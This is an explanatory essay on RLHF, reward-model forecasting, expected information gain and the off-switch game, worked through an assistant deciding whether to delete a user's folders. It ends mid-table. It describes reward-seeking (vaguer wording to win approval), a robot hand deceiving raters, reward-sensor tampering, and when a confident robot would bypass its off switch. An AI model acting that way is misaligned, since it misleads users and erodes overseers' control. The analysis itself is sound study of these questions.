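# When a learner can predict its teacher's answer before asking

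## The learner, the teacher and what an answer is for

When an AI system learns from human feedback, people judge what it does, and their judgements shape what it does next. The learner is the AI system, which asks, predicts and acts. It might draft a reply, propose a change to a program, or ask permission to delete a file. The teacher is whoever answers, by approving the proposal, rejecting it, or choosing between two versions. A teacher may be the user who wants the work done, a contractor paid to rate outputs, or an overseer responsible for the system.

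Developers adopted the method for goals that people can recognise but cannot write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is unclear how to define success as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, but an onlooker can tell whether the egg came out right.

The teacher's answer is useful in this arrangement because the learner does not have it yet. As learners improve, they can more often predict the answer. A system that has learned from a lot of human writing, or from many of the teacher's earlier answers, can often predict the reply to a proposal before making the proposal. How useful the reply still is depends on its purpose. Some of this prediction is also built in by design, because the standard way to train a language model on human judgements starts by training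 a second model to predict them.

### From comparisons to a trained model

That standard way is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, receives a number (the reward) for each one, and adjusts itself to receive more reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers first teach a model that only continues text to answer questions. They then collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

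Each record in the dataset comes from a comparison of two replies. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One reply suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline. The other advises the student to plead a busy schedule and let the professor deal with it. The rater marks the first as better, and the dataset gains a record that contains the question, the winner and the loser, but not the rater's reasons.

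*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the model whose training method it reused for ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine replies at a time. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

The reward model reads a question and a reply and outputs a single score. To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, then

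P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Suppose the polite reply scores 2 and the curt one scores 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the rater picks the polite reply. A gap of 2 would give 0.88, and a gap of zero 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates how likely each is to win. Only the gap counts, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73. The reward model therefore cannot learn from a comparison whether either reply is good. Two harmful replies would get the same gap as two excellent ones if raters favoured the first over the second equally often.

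The formula has a justification in the theory of choice. Zeng and colleagues derive it by assuming that a teacher attaches a fixed value to each option, perceives that value with random error, and picks whichever option looks better at the moment. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the choice probabilities match the formula exactly. Real raters also make mistakes unrelated to how close the options are. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

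Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks the polite reply and 1.31 if they pick the curt one. The push on the score gap is one minus the same probability, which is 0.27 for the polite reply and 0.73 for the curt one. An answer hardly changes the reward model if the model already gave it a high probability. Information theory makes this relation exact by measuring surprise in bits.

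People are mostly absent from the last step. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts without any human labels. The language model wrote a reply, the reward model scored it, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model to score higher. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, people judged less than 1% of what the learner did. Developers can ask the teacher for new comparisons as the learner changes, which Christiano and colleagues found kept the learner from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

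A second safeguard is a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. According to Zeng and colleagues, the policy that best balances score against drift multiplies the starting probability of each reply by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If the starting model gives only the polite and the curt reply, each half the time, then with β at 1 the trained model gives the polite reply 73% of the time, which matches the share of raters who would prefer it. With a weaker penalty, β at 0.1, it gives the polite reply 99.995% of the time, even though about one rater in four would prefer the curt one.

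By 2026 RLHF was one part of a longer training process. Lambert places it between instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for instance, whether a sum is right. A grader is the person or program that scores the learner's output. Sometimes a model replaces the human rater. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods at Google DeepMind, and every "human" choice came from a large reward model that had learned from real human feedback. The best method needed fewer than 20,000 of these choices to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000, partly because it requested choices on the pairs where its own forecasts disagreed most.

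### How well the reward model forecasts

A reward model predicts the teacher's answer. Christiano and colleagues call theirs a "preference-predictor", and Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs "to predict which model output our labelers would prefer". In the last step, the language model learns from these predictions rather than directly from the teacher's judgement.

The forecasts are good but not reliable. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues picked the winner in 72.4% of comparisons by the contractors they had learned from. Any two of those contractors agreed with each other about as often, 72.6% of the time. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs with a clear human winner, where random guessing would score 50%. A proprietary model scored between 72% and 88% depending on the subject, and a public one between 57% and 71%. Both did best in mathematics, and the public model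 did worst in coding. The samples were small, from 120 to 376 pairs per subject.

Disagreement among teachers limits how accurately a learner can predict a teacher's answer, but a prediction can still match a teacher more often than another teacher does. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts judged 5,651 pairs of texts, with three experts per pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper treats as a practical upper bound for models trained on such labels. But suppose each expert independently has an 80% chance of preferring text A. Two experts then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always predicts A matches a given expert 80% of the time.

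### What an answer does

A small example helps separate the different purposes of an answer. An AI assistant is tidying a user's computer and finds some old folders. Deleting them is worth +10 if the user wants them gone and −20 if not, while leaving them alone is worth 0. If the assistant assigns probability p to the user wanting them gone, deleting without asking is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20 on average, which is positive when p is above two thirds. The assistant can also ask first, and the user will say yes or no.

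The user's yes is evidence about what the user wants, and it should raise p. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general method for interpreting such evidence. The learner treats whatever the person did as a choice from a set of options, assumes that better options are exponentially more likely to be chosen, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. For two options, the assumption reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. The method also covers acts that aren't meant as messages. For example, a person who switches off a robot could have left it running, so the robot can infer that stopping at that point was better than what it was about to do.

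The yes may also be a training signal. If the developer later trains on records of the session, the answer changes the system and makes similar proposals more likely, perhaps with other users too. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward is better understood as something that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", strengthening routines such as recognising litter and picking it up, than as a measure of how good an outcome is. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, design an agent that treats reward as evidence about an unknown true goal. The two accounts fit different systems, because Everitt and Hutter's agent is built to draw inferences from reward, whereas in RLHF the score adjusts the language model regardless of what the model has inferred.

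Finally, the yes is permission. It entitles the assistant to delete the folders, and a no would have been a veto. Jeon and colleagues' example of the switched-off robot shows that one act can do this job and the work of evidence together: the button halts the robot now and informs it about the future. (The off-switch game, a model of when a machine gains by letting a person stop it, builds on the same act.)

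An answer can do any one of these jobs without the others. The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's replies supplied evidence and a training signal, but they authorised nothing. A click doesn't change the model if no developer trains on that session. A program that grades arithmetic trains the learner without giving it permission to do anything.

The effect of predicting an answer depends on what the answer is for. A learner that correctly predicts a yes already has the evidence that the answer would provide. Training can use predicted answers in place of real ones, as the last step of RLHF does, but any errors in the predictions carry over into the training. Permission is harder to replace, because a user who would have said yes has still not said it, and a more accurate prediction does not change that.

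### What a learner can predict

The simplest thing to predict is the answer to a single question, such as whether this user will agree to the deletion. Similarly, a reward model predicts which of two replies the teacher would prefer.

A learner that can predict the teacher's answer to each of its possible actions can use those predictions to help choose what the teacher sees. The assistant could ask "Delete 14 folders, including Tax 2019?" or "Free up some space?", and might predict that the vaguer wording is more likely to get a yes. RLHF already contains this kind of selection. Asghari and colleagues' program draws sixteen replies to a prompt and trains the language model on those that the reward model ranks highest and lowest. When a trained system makes the selection itself, acting on what it believes the grader rewards even where users or developers want something else, the behaviour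 is called reward-seeking.

How well a learner can predict an answer also depends on who gives it. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the preferences of contractors in their training group with 72.4% accuracy, and those of contractors outside it with 69.6%. The drop is small, but all of these people worked for the same project. They were also not the users who had written the prompts, and could only guess what those users meant. They were told to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so a learner that knew which task a contractor was doing could have predicted the answers better. Individual taste is harder to predict. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained several small reward models to rate replies tailored to a particular person, and their scores had a rank correlation of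 only about 0.3 with human ratings (1 would be perfect agreement). Those human ratings came from annotators, and the paper concedes that the best judge would be the person the reply was meant for.

A learner can have any of these abilities without knowing what is good. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program that can tamper with its own reward sensor. The program may be unable to tell which board positions are wins, and so assign a probability of one third to each possible verdict (win, loss, neither). Yet it can predict with certainty that the sensor will report a win after being rigged. Everitt and Hutter propose barring any action for which these two forecasts disagree, but leave open how a designer would specify the first robustly.

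A similar gap arises with human teachers, even without tampering. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a robotic hand trained to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat images, and the hand learned to place itself between the object and the viewer so that it appeared to be grasping. A learner that predicted the raters' judgments perfectly would have predicted their approval of this false grasp.

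In the folder example, p is the probability that the user wants the folders gone. It equals the probability that the user clicks yes only if the user knows what the folders contain, reads the question and answers truthfully. If the user approves 95% of requests without reading them, the assistant can predict the answer almost perfectly, but the answer doesn't change p. If p is one half, deleting the folders still loses 5 points on average.

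## How much a foreseen answer can still teach

The penalty that developers use to fit a reward model also measures information. With logarithms to base 2, it is the surprise of an answer y, in bits:

surprise(y) = −log₂ P(y).

An answer that the learner gave a probability of one half carries 1 bit, like the toss of a fair coin. An answer it gave a probability of one quarter carries 2 bits, and an answer it was certain of carries none. In the late-assignment example, the rater's answer carries 0.45 bits if they choose the polite reply and 1.89 bits if they choose the curt one.

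Before it asks, the learner does not know which answer it will get, so it can only average the surprise over the possible answers, weighting each by its probability. This average is the entropy, written H. For a yes-or-no question with probability q of a yes,

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

We return to the assistant that asks whether to delete some old folders, and assume for now that the user always answers truthfully. The probability of a yes equals p, the probability that the user wants the folders gone. At p = 0.7 the answer's entropy is 0.88 bits, not far below the maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. At p = 0.99 it is 0.08 bits.

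The two answers behind that small average differ greatly in how much they teach. At p = 0.99, a yes carries only 0.014 bits, while a no carries 6.6 bits and would overturn the assistant's belief. But the assistant expects a no only once in a hundred such requests, so the average stays small.

### Separating ignorance from noise

Real users misread questions and click the wrong button. Entropy counts this kind of unpredictability too, although it teaches the learner nothing about what the user wants. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, use a formula that subtracts it. Let x be the question, Y the answer, and θ whatever the learner is trying to find out, which here is whether the user wants the folders gone. Then

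I(θ; Y | x) = H(Y | x) − E[H(Y | x, θ)].

The first term is the entropy of the answer under the learner's current beliefs. The second is the entropy the answer would still have if the learner knew θ, averaged over the learner's current beliefs about θ. The difference is the expected information gain, a measure that the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956. It is the number of bits of uncertainty about θ that the learner expects the answer to remove. Houlsby and colleagues prefer this form because it needs only the entropies of answers, which are easy to compute for a yes or a no, rather than the entropy of the learner's beliefs about thousands of parameters, which is usually hard to compute.

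Suppose the user answers wrongly 5% of the time. At p = 0.99, the probability of a yes is then 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941, and the entropy of the answer rises to 0.32 bits. Of this, 0.29 bits would remain even if the assistant knew what the user wanted, because the user would still make mistakes. The expected gain is about 0.04 bits, half the gain from a truthful user, even though the answer is harder to predict. At p = 0.7, the mistakes reduce the gain from 0.88 to 0.62 bits.

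The unexpected no also becomes weaker evidence. It lowers p from 0.99 to 0.84 instead of to zero, because a no is now five times as likely to be a slip as a real objection. With the stakes assumed earlier, deleting the folders is better on average than keeping them whenever p is above two thirds. An assistant that treated this no purely as evidence would therefore delete them anyway, and the only reason it should not is that the no is also a veto.

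If p is one half and the user clicks at random, the answer has a full bit of entropy, but it would have a full bit even if the assistant knew θ, so the gain is zero. A truthful user's answer is just as unpredictable, but the gain is 1 bit because the two hypotheses (the user wants the folders gone, or wants them kept) predict opposite answers. If both hypotheses instead predicted a near-certain yes, both terms of the formula would be small, and so would the gain. The learner gains much from an answer only when its hypotheses each make fairly confident predictions that contradict one another. Houlsby and colleagues therefore call their method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. They contrast it with selection by entropy alone, which in earlier demonstrations repeatedly chose the noisiest questions.

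The result also depends on what θ includes. Suppose a user never reads the requests and habitually clicks either yes or no, but the assistant does not know which. The answer would carry a full bit about the user's habits and nothing about the folders. Houlsby and colleagues handle such cases by separating the unknowns of interest from "nuisance" ones and computing the gain only for the unknowns of interest. A learner that counted both would rate this question as highly as one asked of a truthful user.

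### Conservation of expected evidence

A learner can expect to become more certain by asking. It cannot expect to become more certain of one particular conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this rule, in an essay of the same name, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Write W for the hypothesis that the user wants the folders gone. Then

P(W) = P(W | yes) P(yes) + P(W | no) P(no).

The left side is the belief before the answer, and the right side is the average belief after it. With the user who errs 5% of the time, a yes has probability 0.941 and raises the assistant's belief from 0.99 to 0.9995. A no has probability 0.059 and lowers it to 0.839. The average is still exactly 0.99 because the small but likely rise offsets the large but unlikely fall.

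If a learner expects the user's answer to make it more confident, on average, that deletion is right, it has made a mistake. Either it should already be more confident, or it has underestimated the chance of a no. Yudkowsky takes his example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. Accusers treated a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also treated a virtuous life as proof because they believed witches pretended to be virtuous. An assistant that read every yes as agreement and dismissed every no as a misclick would reason the same way, and its questions would not test anything.

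### Foreseeing the answer without knowing the value

A learner may foresee the answer, know what the user wants, do both, or do neither. The folder example can illustrate all four cases, with the expected information gain about the user's wishes in each.

| | Value known (p = 0.99) | Value unknown (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer foreseen** | A truthful user, who will almost certainly click yes: 0.08 bits | A user who approves 95% of requests without reading them: 0 bits |
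| **Answer not foreseen** | A user who clicks at random: 0 bits | A truthful user: 1 bit |

The dangerous cell is at the top right, where the learner can predict the answer but does not know the value. A learner that checks only whether it can predict the answer cannot tell this cell from the one to its left, because in both it confidently predicts a yes and is usually right. Skipping the question in the left cell loses almost no evidence, although the assistant still lacks permission. If it skips the question in the right cell, the assistant would be deleting folders that the user is as likely as not to want.

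Asking more often does not help there, because a thousand clicks from a user who doesn't read the requests leave p at one half. The assistant needs an answer that depends on what the user wants, which it might get by asking the user to open the folder and name any file worth keeping. It also needs to keep p separate from its prediction of the click. An ordinary reward model does not do this, since its score comes entirely from raters' choices.

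Tests of reward models can miss the same distinction. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods by which a reward model estimates its own uncertainty. It counts a forecast as confident if the plausible ranges for the two replies' scores do not overlap, and as true if it matches the recorded choice. A confident but false forecast is the worst outcome. But the recorded choice is the rater's answer, so a confident forecast that raters would approve the robotic hand that only appeared to grasp the object would have counted as confident and true. Such a test measures how well a model predicts answers, but not how well it estimates their value.

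### Choosing what to ask

Human judgements are expensive, so it matters to developers which questions are informative. In active learning, the learner chooses its own questions instead of receiving a fixed set of questions with answers.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, how much a rater's choice between two replies teaches the learner depends on the size of the score gap as well as the learner's uncertainty about it. If the learner cannot decide whether the gap is +1 or −1, the two hypotheses give the first reply a 73% and a 27% chance of winning, and the rater's choice has an expected gain of 0.16 bits. If the learner cannot decide between a gap of 4 and a gap of 6, its uncertainty is just as wide, but both hypotheses predict an almost certain win (98.2% and 99.8%), and the expected gain is only 0.005 bits. This supports the rule in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026),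 which directs questions to pairs that are nearly tied. But if the learner already knows that two replies are equally good, each has a 50% chance of winning under every hypothesis, and the rater's choice teaches the learner nothing.

Asghari and colleagues, whose method matched ordinary RLHF with a tenth of the answers, choose which pairs of replies to have judged by measuring disagreement within the reward model. Their learner, a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma language model, writes sixteen replies to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. The reward model has an ensemble of 100 small networks, called heads, on top of one large shared network. The heads start from different random weights, and each estimates the probability that one reply would beat the other. For every pair, the program computes the variance of these 100 probabilities, and it submits the pair with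 the highest variance for judgement. The variance is close to zero if all the heads confidently predict the same winner, or if they all put the probability near one half. Variance is a different quantity from expected information gain, but it also screens out both foreseen answers and pure noise.

One of their prompts asked whether a remark about the water people get from food was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Raters choosing between the first two would reveal almost nothing about what they want, but their choice between the other two would show which reading they accept.

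Choosing questions well accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The method also updated both models after every batch of 64 answers, while ordinary RLHF in this comparison used only choices between replies from the initial model. Asghari and colleagues also mention a 1,000-fold gain, but they extrapolated it by fitting curves to their results and extending them to a million choices, five times as many as they had prompts for.

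The reward model that stood in for human raters was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and also judged the final results. It sampled each choice using the Bradley-Terry formula. The learner's reward model assumed the same formula, so its assumption about the form of the noise in the teacher's answers was correct. That assumption might not hold for human raters, who tire and follow changing instructions.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They tested active selection with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Active selection hardly improved on random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long, though it did prevent some collapses in general ability in a small Gemma model. They tried only one selection rule, on models with at most seven billion parameters.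 The rule first picked prompts on which the model's replies were least predictable, then pairs of replies with the largest gap in implied score. The second step favoured comparisons whose winner the model already predicted, so the result is only weak evidence against selection by disagreement.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared more rules for choosing pairs of replies. The replies came from 30 language models, and another language model judged them. One rule chose the pair whose outcome was most uncertain. Fine-tuning on these pairs raised a model's average score on four benchmarks by 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. Pairs from two rules that matched a reply likely to be good with one likely to be bad raised it by 0.120 and 0.127. For training reward models, the most uncertain pairs did about as well as random ones.

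The most telling comparison paired replies from a small and a large model of the same family and assumed, without using a judge, that the large model's reply was better. Fine-tuning on these pairs gave the highest average gain, 0.137. But reward models trained on them improved by only 0.100 on a separate benchmark, compared with 0.278 for random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this weakness to the narrow range of replies, which all came from the same two models. Even so, the contrast fits the distinction between an answer as evidence and an answer as a training signal. A developer who can foresee the winner learns little by asking, but training on the foreseen result can still improve the language model.

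A learner can also ask questions whose answers are uncertain without reducing the uncertainty that matters. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, analyse an existing method that favours replies whose quality is uncertain. In their example, one reply is good and two are equally poor. It is uncertain how the poor replies compare with the good one, so the method keeps sampling the poor ones. But it compares them with each other, which does not reduce that uncertainty. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, the method remains well short of the best policy for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as the drift penalty β shrinks. They propose comparing replies from the current version of the model with replies from the previous one instead.

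### When the learner is confident and wrong

The learner computes expected information gain from its own probabilities. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that this is a potential gain, based on the learner's own simulation of the answers, and that the actual gain may differ. The more confident a mistaken learner is, the less it expects to learn from the question that would correct it. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that the user wants the folder "Tax 2019" deleted, while a colleague who knows that an audit is possible would put the chance at one half. Under the colleague's probabilities, the expected gain from a truthful answer is 1 bit. Under the assistant's, it is 0.08 bits, or 0.0015 bits if the assistant is 99.99% sure. If the assistant's probability p is 1, the expected gain is exactly zero, and if the user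 sometimes errs, Bayes' rule leaves p at 1 whatever the user answers.

A learner can try to allow for errors in its own model. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, note that expected information gain depends on the model twice, because the model determines both which answers are likely and what each would imply. If the model is wrong, questions can look highly informative and then teach little. Their method chooses questions that would still teach something if the truth differed from the model by a limited amount in the most harmful way. This protects a learner against overrating a question, but not against underrating one. The robust measure never exceeds the ordinary expected gain, so if that gain is near zero under the assistant's model, the robust measure will be near zero too.

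Even the uncertainty estimates of large networks are unreliable. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, describe estimating uncertainty as a key challenge for large reward models. In an ensemble like that of Asghari and colleagues, the heads can all make the same mistake because they share one network. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) measured a similar effect in an ensemble that predicts a robot's movements. Replacing the shared network with independently trained models roughly halved the overconfidence at long range, but intervals that should have contained the true value 68% of the time still contained it only 15% of the time. Reward models may behave differently, but agreement among heads is weak evidence that they are right.

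*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studies cases where a model is highly confident and wrong. Its example is a program that learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the program may rely on colour alone and then label a white dog a cat with high confidence. Active learning would not select the white dog, because it selects cases where the model is unsure.

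Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore ask about the confident predictions. They sort these into groups with similar features and similar confidence, ask for the true label of one case from each group, and then ask more about the groups where they find errors. This relies on confident errors clustering, as the white dogs do, and on the available features distinguishing the clusters. They concede that without such features, no method would do better than blind search. The assistant could similarly ask about some deletions it is already sure about. Asking the user a small random share of the questions whose answers it foresees would do this, even if it had no idea where its errors lay.

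## Why a learner that foresees the answer gains little by waiting for it

Bits measure how much an answer is likely to change the learner's beliefs, but not how much that change matters. One bit about the user's favourite font counts the same as one bit about whether to delete the tax records. To decide whether to wait for the teacher, the learner has to estimate how much better things will go if the teacher decides than if it acts now on its own best guess. The difference, called the value of waiting, is usually small when the learner can already foresee the answer, and it can be negative. This is true even of a learner that wants exactly what its teacher wants and is only unsure what that is.

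### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study the comparison in a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action, such as deleting the folders, whose worth to the human is U. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human. The result is worth U.
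- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Both players receive the same payoff. Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U] on average, because a blocked action contributes nothing. A robot that does not wait picks the better of acting and switching off, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The value of waiting, written Δ, is the difference:

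Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

Theorem 1 covers a rational human, who allows every good action and blocks every bad one. In that case Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. The reason is that waiting now yields the better result in each case, U if the action is good and 0 if it is bad. If the robot would otherwise have acted, waiting saves it the expected loss from bad actions. If it would otherwise have switched off, waiting adds the expected gain from good ones. Δ is therefore the smaller of these two amounts:

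Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0) ).

However confident the robot is, it has no reason to disable its off switch while some doubt remains and the human is rational.

Corollary 1 covers a robot that is certain of U. The robot already knows whether to act, so the human cannot improve on its choice. If the human is rational, Δ is zero, and if the human might decide wrongly, Δ is negative. Freedman and Gleave (2022) note in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* that such a robot is indifferent to proposing its action, since it "already knows how H [the human] will respond".

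### Why free information never hurts

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous" to a theorem about the value of information. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out the version that I. J. Good proved in 1967. Let f range over the available acts, and let E range over the things the learner might find out. Then

Σ P(E) max E[f | E] ≥ max E[f],

where the sum runs over the possible findings and each maximum over the acts. The left side is the value of finding out first and then choosing the best act, and the right side is the value of choosing now.

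The inequality holds because a learner that gets the answer first can still ignore it. If it acts as it would have anyway, its average result is the same as if it had chosen at once. It does better only if some possible answer would change its choice. The answer is therefore worth nothing to a learner that would act the same way whatever the answer was, even if the answer would surprise it.

### The folders again

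In the folder example, U is +10 with probability p and −20 with probability 1 − p. A faultless user approves every wanted deletion and refuses every unwanted one, so waiting is worth 10p. Deleting at once is worth 30p − 20. When p is above two thirds, the assistant would otherwise delete the folders, and

Δ = 10p − (30p − 20) = 20(1 − p).

The expected gain from waiting is the loss that a veto would prevent, multiplied by the chance that a veto is needed. It falls from 6 at p = 0.7 to 0.2 at p = 0.99.

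The value of waiting depends on the stakes as well as the assistant's confidence. If the loss from a wrong deletion were 200 instead of 20, the answer at p = 0.99 would still carry 0.08 bits, but waiting for it would be worth 2 instead of 0.2.

Theorem 1 assumes that asking loses nothing, but in practice a question takes the user's time and delays the work. If each question loses 0.5 on the same scale, the assistant should stop asking once p passes 0.975. An assistant that keeps learning about a truthful user will often reach that point and stop asking, even though its only goal is still to do what the user wants. Freedman and Gleave think this is often the right result. They describe a household robot that, before picking up a mug or rinsing a plate, asks whether it should shut off, and they conclude that nobody would want it. They would prefer a robot that asks only when it is really uncertain,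 provided that its uncertainty is accurate.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) change how the robot forms its beliefs. The human first sends the robot a set of choices, for instance between risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates the human's tastes from these choices, then decides whether to make a new recipe at once, propose it, or do nothing. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if messages carry any penalty, a robot with no remaining uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational human.

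They also simulated 1,000 games in which the robot saw 30 noisy choices. A robot that used only its single best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred. This result follows from their theorem, so the simulation illustrates the result more than it tests it. The result still matters for RLHF because an ordinary reward model also gives each reply a single score. A learner that treated that score as true would have no reason to wait, however inaccurate the score was.

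Developers have begun to build language-model agents that estimate whether an answer is worth waiting for. The agent in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) drafts several questions, predicts the user's likely answers to each, and works out what it would do after each answer. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping.

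*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar agent on household planning, with a language model playing the user. The agent satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. When the user could easily correct a mistake afterwards, the agent often acted first. Ordinary reasoning models, which lack this calculation, asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased.

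Both agents estimate how useful a question would be by predicting its answers, so a false belief about the user can still lead them to skip the question that would correct it.

### A teacher who makes mistakes

Suppose the user clicks the wrong button 5% of the time. A wanted deletion now goes ahead with probability 0.95, and an unwanted one with probability 0.05. Waiting is worth 9.5p − (1 − p) = 10.5p − 1, so when p is above two thirds,

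Δ = (10.5p − 1) − (30p − 20) = 19 − 19.5p.

The gain from waiting is 5.35 at p = 0.7, not much less than with a user who never makes mistakes, but it falls to −0.305 at p = 0.99. Once p exceeds about 0.974, the assistant prefers not to wait, even if asking carries no penalty.

At p = 0.99, the user's vetoes prevent unwanted deletions worth 0.19 on average, but they also block wanted deletions worth 0.495. Almost every deletion the assistant proposes is wanted, so most vetoes are mistakes. The more accurate the assistant becomes, the more accurate the user has to be for waiting to be worthwhile. The user must err less than 46% of the time at p = 0.7, and less than 2% of the time at p = 0.99.

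Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. They show that five numbers settle the robot's choice: the probability p that the action is good, the average gain g if it is good, the average loss l if it is bad, the probability r₊ that the human allows a good action, and the probability r₋ that the human blocks a bad one. Waiting is worth

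p r₊ g − (1 − p)(1 − r₋) l.

(The printed theorem has r₋ where it should have 1 − r₋, but the proof uses the correct term.) Wängberg and colleagues model a mistaken human as someone who wants the opposite of what is good for them. Benavoli and colleagues object to this interpretation, but the formula does not depend on it.

A confident assistant loses by waiting only if the user sometimes refuses wrongly. At p = 0.99, if the user never blocks a wanted deletion but lets 5% of unwanted ones through, waiting is still worth 0.19. If the user instead catches every unwanted deletion but blocks 5% of wanted ones, Δ falls to −0.295. Wrongly approving a deletion does no extra harm, because the assistant would have gone ahead anyway, but wrongly refusing one stops something useful.

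Real users may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this with the curve π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula. A larger β means a more error-prone human. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove a simple rule. Waiting is at least as good as the alternatives exactly when

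|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

With β at 1 and σ at 2, the robot waits if it expects the action to be worth between −2 and 2. If learning halves σ, the range shrinks to a quarter of its width, between −0.5 and 0.5. This rule applies to a robot acting alone. Agrawal and colleagues also show that two robots that would each wait alone may stop waiting when they act together, depending on how the effects of their actions combine.

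Sometimes a learner is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car can already determine what it should do, and the child isn't able to judge whether it should stop.

Designers could try to keep a robot deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot first gets a noisy reading of the human's preference. Extra uncertainty increased Δ, but the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss from extra uncertainty was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

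### When the answer will be yes whatever the truth

In the cases above, the learner could foresee the answer because it had a good idea of what the teacher wanted. It may also foresee the answer because the teacher isn't paying attention. If the user approves every request without reading it, waiting is worth 30p − 20, the same as deleting at once. When p is above two thirds, Δ is zero. At p = 0.5, proposing the deletion loses 5 on average, while leaving the folders alone loses nothing.

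| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
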